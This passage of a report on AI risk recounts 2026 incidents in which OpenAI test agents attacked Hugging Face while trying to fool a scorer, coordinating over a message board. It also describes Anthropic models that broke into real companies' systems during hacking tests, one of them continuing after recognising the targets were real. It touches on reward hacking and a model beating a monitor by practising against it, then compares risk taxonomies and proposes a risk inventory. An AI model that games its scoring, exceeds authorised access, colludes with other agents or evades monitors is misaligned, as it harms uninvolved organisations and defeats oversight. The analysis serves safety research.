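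Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

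OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

According to OpenAI, some agents refused to take part, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The ordinary goal of getting a passing score, shared by hundreds of capable agents, was enough to produce a serious attack.

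These findings are limited because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact unpublished information, although METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions without this being disclosed in the report. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

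Several barriers could have stopped the attack. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual product safeguards to these tests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also hadn't run the program that monitors agents' written reasoning. The company later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that people had missed earlier chances too. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

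California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. In the lawsuit, he calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" because its conduct could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

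Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May support that claim, but the agents used previously unknown flaws, which makes it less clear-cut. OpenAI also can't blame a criminal user, because no outsider directed the agents.

### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests run with a partner, Irregular.

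| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How models reached the internet | They exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems | Someone had left the connection open by mistake |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed |
| Apparent aim | To pass the test by fooling the scorer | To complete the assigned hacking exercise |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months after the earliest case |

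Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. When the models reached real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise. In the most damaging incident, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems in that time.

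The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that it had broken into a real company, which is the response Anthropic wants. However, three incidents in different tests are too few to show that newer models behave better.

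In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

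### Optimising against an imperfect measure

Cheating agents and human attackers can find the same kinds of flaw because both search for the places where a measure is wrong. Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to score well on something they can calculate. For a chatbot, this is often a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. If q is the true quality of an answer y and e is the reward model's error, the score is:

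r(y) = q(y) + e(y)

Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high r. At first these are mostly better answers, but as the search gets more thorough, more of them are answers with a large e, which the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores almost every answer correctly, on a scale from 0 to 10, but gives 12 to one worthless answer in every 10,000. If the developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that this answer is worthless is about 0.1%. With 10,000 answers it is about 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%. The reward model's error rate is the same in each case, but generating more answers makes it more likely that one of its rare errors determines which answer is kept.

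Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers using the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the best, the true gain roughly followed this formula:

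true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the answers are no better than they would be without optimisation.

An evasion attack searches for a model's errors, much as training can find errors in a reward. In February, for example, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. Fixing one error at a time has the same weakness in both cases, because the next search may find another.

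The analogy between an attacker and a training process fails in some important ways. An attacker sets out to cause errors, whereas training finds them only because they raise the score, and many of them are harmless. OpenAI describes, for example, an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Developers can also limit over-optimisation by stopping early, near the peak of the curve, but they have no such control over an attacker. The analogy fits better for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which discussed the scorer in their written reasoning, planned ways to fool it and shared what they learned. Defenders facing agents like these need the methods they would use against a human intruder, even though the cause in this case was a badly designed test.

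### Multiplying the links

To estimate how likely a whole chain is, people often multiply the probabilities of its links. Suppose that in a typical round of hacking tests, agents have a 0.1 chance of getting out of their sandbox, monitoring has a 0.3 chance of failing to stop them in time, and escaped agents have a 0.05 chance of seriously damaging another organisation. These are invented numbers, and their product is:

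0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0015

That is about one round in 670. But the multiplication is correct only if 0.3 is the chance that monitoring fails in rounds where agents have already got out, and 0.05 is the chance of damage in rounds where agents have got out and monitoring has failed. An analyst who used averages over all rounds instead would assume that the links are independent.

They aren't independent if they share a cause. Suppose that the company runs one round in ten with most of its safeguards switched off.

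| | Safeguards off (1 round in 10) | Safeguards on (9 rounds in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get out | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Monitoring fails | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Serious damage | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The averages match the original numbers exactly. Even if the links are independent within each kind of round, the overall probability is now:

0.1 × (0.55 × 0.75 × 0.41) + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.01) ≈ 0.017

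This is about 11 times the first answer, or one round in 59. More than half of the escapes happen in rounds with the safeguards off, when monitoring and damage control are also likely to fail. Almost all of the danger therefore comes from a tenth of the rounds, and changing how the company runs those rounds would help more than strengthening any single link in the others.

OpenAI's tests had a common cause of this kind. The decision to run them with reduced safeguards made the agents more likely to attack other systems, and the missing monitor made it less likely that anyone would notice. A common cause can also make the product of the probabilities too high, for example if the first sign of an escape leads a company to shut everything down.

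### Safeguards that conflict

Testing models without their safeguards helps a company learn what a criminal or a misaligned model could do, but it can also create the danger it is meant to measure. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal and check the sandbox, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor agents as they work. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

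Releasing a model's weights creates a sharper conflict. Outside researchers can then look for backdoors and misalignment without the company's permission, and a small group can't keep the model's abilities to itself, which reduces the danger of an AI-enabled coup. But a criminal no longer has to steal the model, and needs only enough computing power to run it and remove its safeguards. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. A company can release a withheld model later but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so there is a good case for waiting when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

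Publishing a flaw informs defenders and attackers at the same time. With ordinary software, the usual compromise is to tell the maker first and the public after a fix is ready. OpenAI, for example, privately told JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited in JFrog's software. This compromise works less well for flaws in models, because there may never be a complete fix. Balcells Obeso and colleagues described the general kind of data that got past their monitor. Their description could help other companies improve their screening, but it also gives attackers a place to start.

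Secrecy about a defence can slow attackers down. Claude beat Anthropic's monitor partly because it could practise against it, which is a reason to keep such monitors private. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes and other companies from learning from incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. World Internet Conference researchers found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

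Companies can also refuse to let investigators in. METR acknowledged that its report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. This concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it again.

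## How existing inventories classify these risks

Researchers, governments and companies have drawn up many separate lists of AI risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74. Lessons from incidents would be easier to share if everyone classified them under the same headings.

A hypothetical case helps compare these lists. Thieves copy the weights of a leading model from its developer's servers and retrain the copy until it stops refusing harmful requests. They then use it to plan an attack on a hospital's computer network. The theft exploits a security weakness, and planning the attack is malicious use. If carried out, the attack could kill patients, but it would not threaten humanity as a whole.

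### Sorting by cause and by subject

The largest list is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which collects risks from other lists. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the documents' authors to suggest others, and followed up references. They copied each risk from the first 43 documents into a database, with a quotation and page number.

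The team then tried to sort the risks with the existing classification that fitted them best, changed it wherever something didn't fit, and repeated the process. A single scheme didn't work because some documents listed broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others listed narrower hazards, such as misuse. The team made two schemes instead, one for causes and one for subjects.

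The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new entries from nine more frameworks. According to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository now contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Many entries describe much the same risk in different words, so the total is a poor guide to how many separate dangers exist.

The causal scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Of the 1,612 risks in the database in March 2025, 41% were attributed to AI systems and 39% to humans. By intent, 34% were intentional and 35% unintentional. The rest were unclear in the source documents or had some other cause.

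"Intentional" here means that the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so an AI system can also cause harm intentionally. Dividing risks by intent alone would therefore put a criminal's use of AI in the same category as a takeover by a misaligned system. This classification separates them by also labelling whether a human or an AI had the intention. Lin and colleagues' division into safety and security has no such label.

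The second scheme sorts the same risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages below cover the 65 documents in the repository in March 2025.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents that cover it | Share of all listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 68% | 12% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 46% | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 71% | 16% |
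| Human–computer interaction | 2 | 49% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 76% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 75% | 26% |

The privacy and security domain appears in 68% of the documents, mostly because of privacy. Only 37% cover attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses that allow them, compared with 57% that cover the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 48% that cover AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 19.

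These percentages measure how much attention a risk has received, and that attention can lag behind events. Only 5% of the documents discuss risks from several AI agents interacting, but hundreds of agents worked together in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Existential risk has no domain of its own, but could come under mass harm, dangerous capabilities, loss of human autonomy, concentration of power or AI systems with conflicting goals. Neither scheme records how likely or severe a risk is, although Slattery and colleagues suggest others could add expert ratings. A user can therefore filter the database for harms people cause on purpose, but not for harms humanity could never recover from.

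The hospital case fits three subdomains. The theft is an attack on an AI system, the plan belongs with cyberattacks, and the model's skill at hacking is a dangerous capability. This overlap helps people searching the database, who can find the case under any of the three, but anyone adding up the entries would count it three times. The AI Incident Database avoids this by giving each incident a single category, but that category would cover only part of the case.

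In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and 4.3 is fraud, but on the website the numbers are swapped, so either number is ambiguous unless its source is given.

### Two reports for governments

Bengio and colleagues use only three categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*:

- malicious use, which covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
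- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks, which cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Loss of control is in the same category as a chatbot inventing facts. This makes sense if the categories describe causes, since in both cases the system does something its makers did not want. But it groups one of the least severe harms with the most severe.

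None of the three categories includes attacks on models. They appear in the chapter on managing risk, mainly as a reason why safeguards fail. This choice is defensible, because a jailbreak usually hurts nobody until someone uses the answer. In the hospital case, however, only the cyberattack would count as a risk, and someone who reads only the risk chapter could miss that better protection of the weights would have prevented the attack.

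The 2026 edition also deliberately leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered, because it deals only with risks that arise from the most advanced abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that "systemic risk" has two meanings. They use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, while European Union (EU) law uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Loss of control is classed as a malfunction in their report but as a systemic risk under EU law.

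The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 sorts risks by what they affect and briefly assesses the evidence and severity for each area.

| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents and rapid growth | Substantial harm already |
| Reliability of information | False content still spreading, with unreliable detection | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
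| Critical systems, such as healthcare and energy | More high-risk uses and more overreliance | Growing, and potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Changes in jobs, education and thinking still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly tests of abilities and expert judgement | Some harm already, and potentially severe |

The first four areas are defined by subject and the last by severity, so an event that gets worse can move into the last area. A cyberattack on a hospital is misuse, for example, but one that brought down civilisation would belong in the last area. That area also combines catastrophic and existential risks, so it doesn't distinguish events humanity could recover from from those it couldn't. The report excludes military uses of AI, which is a large gap for anyone who wants a full list of catastrophic risks.

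The response depends on a separate grid of urgency against potential consequences. Besides the rapid response and pre-deployment precautions described earlier, the responses are long-term monitoring for widespread harms that build up slowly and routine management for minor harms that are easy to correct. The grid applies to situations instead of whole areas, so two kinds of misuse can call for different responses, and a situation can move to another part of the grid as abilities spread or safeguards improve.

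The hospital case clearly counts as misuse. It might also count as a risk to critical systems, although that area mainly concerns AI that hospitals and other services have built into their own work. Under the report's scheme, one incident can involve several areas, and whoever classifies it identifies the main impact.

On the grid, a planned attack on a hospital counts as urgent, and its consequences could be severe and irreversible. The recommended precautions include testing the system before deployment and keeping the option to shut it down. The developer could have taken both precautions on its own servers, but it can't shut down a copy that thieves run on their own computers.

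### Catalogues of attacks

Security teams use more detailed lists that describe what an attacker might do. One of these, ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how). In May, it contained 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly to keep up with new attacks, many of them on AI agents.

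ATLAS labels each technique by its "maturity", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research. Higher levels are for techniques that have worked in realistic demonstrations or that real attackers have used. The label does not measure severity, so a technique that has worked only in a laboratory may be far more dangerous than one that criminals already use.

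The hospital case would fall under two MITRE catalogues, so a team that used only one would miss half of it. Stealing a model belongs in ATLAS. An attack on a hospital's ordinary computers belongs mainly in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hacking techniques, even if AI planned it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that the October edition of ATT&CK had added techniques that use AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

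The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, publishes a much shorter list for people who build applications on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, followed by leaks of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", which roughly means that an AI system can do more than it should.

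For the first time, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. This makes the order more credible, although attacks that victims never notice or report can't influence it. Developers can use the ranking to decide what to work on first, but it doesn't measure how much harm each risk could do.

This list omits the hospital case entirely. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the 2025 edition dropped model theft, and that the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories but reordered eight of them. Dropping theft is reasonable for the intended readers, since a company that rents a model has no weights to lose. But for a company that trains its own models, a checklist based on the ten categories would leave out what may be its most valuable asset. The attack itself is missing because the hospital's network is not a language-model application.

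Cisco tried to close such gaps by putting attacks on AI and harmful AI content into one framework. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. The framework could record the hospital case as both an attack on an AI system and harmful output. The report also rates rival frameworks on seven features, such as supply chain coverage. Cisco gives its own framework a "Yes" on all seven, so the comparison is more useful for finding gaps in the others than for judging Cisco's.

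Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduced a second version with two major changes. One merged prompt injection and jailbreaks, which had been separate objectives, into "goal hijacking". Experts had often disagreed about which category an attack belonged to, and this made automatic detectors less reliable. Cisco kept the distinction at a lower level because the right defence still depends on where the hostile text comes from.

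The second change added an objective for agents that go wrong without an attacker, by exceeding their authority, drifting to a different goal or cheating on the measure of success. If a user, a tool or a poisoned document caused the failure, it counts as goal hijacking instead. Cisco classifies the Hugging Face attack as both cheating and exceeding authority. A security catalogue that includes such failures comes closer to covering misalignment, but it still has no way to distinguish a deleted database from a permanent loss of human control.

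These catalogues contain so little about severity for a good reason. The same prompt injection could reveal a canteen menu or a hospital's patient records, so the harm depends on the system under attack as well as the technique.

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, tries to add a measure of severity by testing a particular system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results on how often an old version of GPT-4 revealed an email address from earlier in its prompt. It did so in 0% of trials without encouragement, 51% after one example of such a leak, and 84% after three. On a scale from 0 to 5, these results scored 1, 4 and 5. The final grade was E, the lowest, because the method uses the worst result instead of the average.

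For personal data a model has memorised in training, the top severity score starts at a 30% leak rate, compared with 60% for data in the prompt. The threshold is lower because users have some idea of what they typed, but people whose data was in the training set may not know the model has it. The scores still mostly measure how often a safeguard fails and don't reflect how many people a failure would hurt, so they couldn't be used to compare a leaked email address with an attack on a hospital.

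### What the law counts as catastrophic

Laws need boundaries that a court or regulator can apply. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

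Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the law applies to companies whether they sign or not.

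The code treats theft of weights mainly as a security problem, with its own commitments, rather than as a fifth systemic risk. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the attack on the hospital went ahead, the developer might have to file both reports, though the second would depend on it finding out that the attackers had used its model.

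California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
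- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under this wording, the hospital case would meet the definition if the stolen model carried out the attack by itself and more than 50 patients died. It probably wouldn't if the thieves carried out the attack themselves, following the model's plan, however many died. The theft itself is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer could discover it in time to warn others and still have no duty under this law to report it.

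SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would not cover a very capable model trained with fewer. The World Internet Conference avoids this problem by defining advanced AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold, but such a definition would be harder to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought its definition close to California's. Both laws use "catastrophic" for events far smaller than Chin's threshold of several million deaths. A company could therefore report a "catastrophic risk" that most researchers on existential risk would regard as a serious accident.

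China's main list was released at a national cybersecurity event in September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It is not a binding law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society, including a possible loss of human control. This scheme comes closer than most to separating attacks on AI, misuse of AI and existential risk. The framework also grades risks by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it.

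In the hospital case, the theft of weights is an inherent risk because it exploits flaws in computing infrastructure, and the attack is an application risk because AI has spread the ability to hack. This division is fairly sensible, since the two entries describe different steps. Misaligned behaviour is harder to classify. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks other systems appears under inherent risks as unexpected behaviour and under application risks as an autonomous cyberattack. If nobody could stop it, it would also be a derivative risk.

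The framework's supply-chain risks include other countries cutting off access to chips and software. This is more a danger to China's AI industry than a danger from AI, which shows that a list of risks can also reflect the interests of the government that produced it.

### Developers' capability thresholds

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 AI companies that published or updated their own frameworks for severe risks in 2025. Most such frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights more strictly once the model could give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon.

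| Framework | Dangers with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and opportunities for a model to sabotage important work |
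| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale fraud |

All four frameworks include chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and restricts their use, but its February framework set no formal threshold for them. Only Meta has a threshold for fraud, and it concerns scams large enough to cause widespread economic damage. None has a threshold for fake sexual images or surveillance, though people already suffer these harms. Companies deal with such harms mainly through ordinary usage rules and reserve thresholds for more severe dangers. As lists of AI risks, these frameworks therefore omit much of the misuse on record.

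The model in the hospital case might have passed a threshold for cyberattacks under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework. If so, its developer would have promised to guard the weights more closely. Most of the other promised safeguards would no longer work if someone stole the weights.

### The hospital case across the lists

| List | Attacks on AI and security weaknesses | Malicious use | Existential risk | Hospital case |
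|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | One subdomain | One domain | Spread over several subdomains | Counted three times |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Under safeguards | One category | Mainly loss of control, under malfunctions | Counted once, without the theft |
| World Internet Conference | Partly under critical systems | One area | Shares an area with catastrophic risk | Counted once or twice |
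| MITRE ATLAS | The whole catalogue | Mostly in ATT&CK | No category | Split between two catalogues |
| OWASP's ten risks | The whole list, except theft of weights | No category | No category | Missed |
| Cisco | Attackers' objectives | Partly under harmful content | No category | Could count twice |
| EU code of practice | Security commitments | Three of the four named risks | Partly under loss of control | Up to two reports |
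| California's SB 53 | Reportable if theft leads to injury | Only the most severe cases | No separate category | Missed unless someone is hurt |
| China's framework | Inherent risks | Application risks | Derivative risks | Counted twice |
| Developers' frameworks | Protection of weights | Weapons and usually cyberattacks | Partly under automated research and loss of control | Covered mainly up to the theft |

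The lists count the case more than once when they have separate headings for different steps in the same chain of events. They miss all or part of the case when it falls outside their purpose. These problems need different solutions, because a shared incident number would show that several entries describe one case but wouldn't help when nobody had a reason to record a theft.

The differences would matter to a government that tried to combine statistics from several lists. A hundred cases like this one would count 300 times under MIT's subdomains and not at all under OWASP's ten risks.

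## What a combined inventory should contain

A combined inventory would record the theft, the planning and the attack in the hospital case as linked entries, so that readers would see every step but count the case only once. The inventory proposed below borrows much of its design from risk registers, which are similar lists that companies and governments keep of other dangers. However, its set of fields, list of entries and separate rule for irreversible harm are a new synthesis that no published standard prescribes.

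### What existing registers offer

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible, works out what could go wrong in a particular use, measures the danger and acts on it. Chin notes that the framework doesn't prescribe specific types of risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of any kind, recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

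Hyperproof's *How to Build and Maintain a Risk Register*, a software vendor's guide, lists six items that each entry should contain at least: a description, impact, probability, owner, rank and response.

National registers are a closer model because they have to compare very different dangers. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes 95 risks and scenarios, from terrorist attacks to heavy snow. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural disasters over five years and the chance of attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. They assess every risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. This prevents them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to government guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

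This method would handle existential risk badly. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and human extinction may be one of them. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the top impact rating starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone would get the same rating. The register also puts the long-term effects of AI in a separate analysis of "chronic" risks, which harm a country gradually over years.

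### Twelve fields

In the table, "established" fields are common in ordinary registers, "adapted" ones draw on research into AI risks, and "new" ones are additions.

| Field | What to record | Why it is needed | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and intent | Who or what starts the harm, and whether on purpose | The threat of prison may deter a criminal but not a software fault | Adapted |
| Role of the AI | Target, tool or source of the harm | The role affects which defences can work | New |
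| Assets and people exposed | What could be damaged and who could be hurt | The victims may never have used the system | Established |
| Route to harm | Each step from the first cause to the injury or loss | Every step is a chance to stop the harm | Adapted |
| Range of severity | A typical case, a reasonable worst case and the most extreme credible case | A single figure hides either the common case or the disaster | Adapted |
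| Reversibility | What nobody could undo, and for whom | Severe harm can be temporary, and minor harm permanent | Adapted |
| Likelihood and its basis | A range, its unit, and whether it comes from counts, tests or judgement | A measured rate and a guess can look identical | Established |
| Grade of evidence | Many incidents, a few incidents, tests only, or judgement only | Readers can see which steps have happened | Adapted |
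| Safeguards and their tests | Each defence, who tested it, how, and on which version | An untested defence may not work | Adapted |
| Links | Entries that cause this one, follow from it or share a cause with it | Links reveal chains and prevent double counting | Established |
| Owner | One person or body that must act | A risk that everyone shares may get no attention | Established |
| Trigger for review | Events that reopen the entry before its next scheduled review | AI systems can change faster than a yearly review | New |

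The inventory should state whether each likelihood is per attempt, per year or per century, because a 2% chance is a very different risk in each case. For malicious risks, the 2023 UK register bases its likelihood estimates on the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. An AI inventory could record these separately, since a new model might increase attackers' capability without changing how many people want to attack.

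Each step of the route should have its own evidence grade. A single grade for "loss of control" would either overstate the evidence for the last step or leave out the evidence that the break-in at Hugging Face provides for the first.

The safeguards field should also show what nobody has tested. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do this in their audit method. Their entry on leaks of personal data lists three ways a leak can happen. They have no test yet for one of them, in which one customer's data reaches another, so the entry shows an empty slot. They also record which version of their taxonomy each audit used, because definitions change.

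A risk's owner will usually be different from the people exposed to it. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts, in three rounds in late 2025, to rate 24 AI risks, including who was vulnerable to each and who was responsible for dealing with it. On five-point scales, members of the public affected by AI typically got a 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only a 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models got a 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study's definition of responsibility is also a good test for choosing an owner. It covers who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm.

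### The minimum entries

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a checklist makes people less likely to overlook a risk, but warns that its own long catalogue isn't exhaustive. The 28 entries below are a minimum.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Evasion; jailbreaks; poisoning and backdoors; extraction of private data |
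| Security weaknesses | Prompt injection of agents; flaws in software and suppliers; theft of weights; unauthorised distillation |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks; fraud and impersonation; fake sexual images; influence operations; surveillance and repression; biological, chemical and other weapons; seizure of power |
| Accidents | Wrong outputs in high-stakes decisions; destructive mistakes by agents; failures between interacting agents; military accidents and escalation |
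| Slow social harms | Discrimination; job losses and inequality; overreliance on AI; loss of trustworthy information; concentration of economic power; environmental damage |
| Misalignment | Cheating and unauthorised actions; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control |

The inventory includes accidents and slow social harms because the four kinds of risk alone would leave out many serious harms. For example, the World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. There was no attacker, and the incident posed no threat to humanity. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones.

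Slow harms could also become very severe. Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks still had an average estimate above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

Existential risk is a level of severity that several entries could reach, so it has no entry of its own. The entries for weapons, seizure of power and both kinds of loss of control should each carry an existential risk flag. The slow harms might need a shared flag, since the accumulative route to existential catastrophe depends on how they combine.

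Some well-known risks matter mainly as causes of other risks. Competitive dynamics, a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the experts' highest severity rating at 3.49 out of 5. A race harms people mainly by making accidents, thefts and misalignment more likely, so an inventory should record it once as a shared cause and link it to those entries. Similarly, at each update, the UK Government requires the officials responsible for a sudden risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse.

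### Five entries filled in

The figures in this table come from the tests, surveys and incidents described in earlier sections. The owners and triggers are part of the proposal.

| Field | Jailbreak | Prompt injection of an office agent | AI-aided fraud | Theft of frontier weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and intent | A user deliberately gets past safeguards | An outsider hides instructions in an email or file | Criminals want money | A state, a gang or an insider wants the model | A misaligned system, or someone who directs it |
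| Role of the AI | Target, then tool | Target, then tool | Tool | Target, then possibly tool | Source, or tool |
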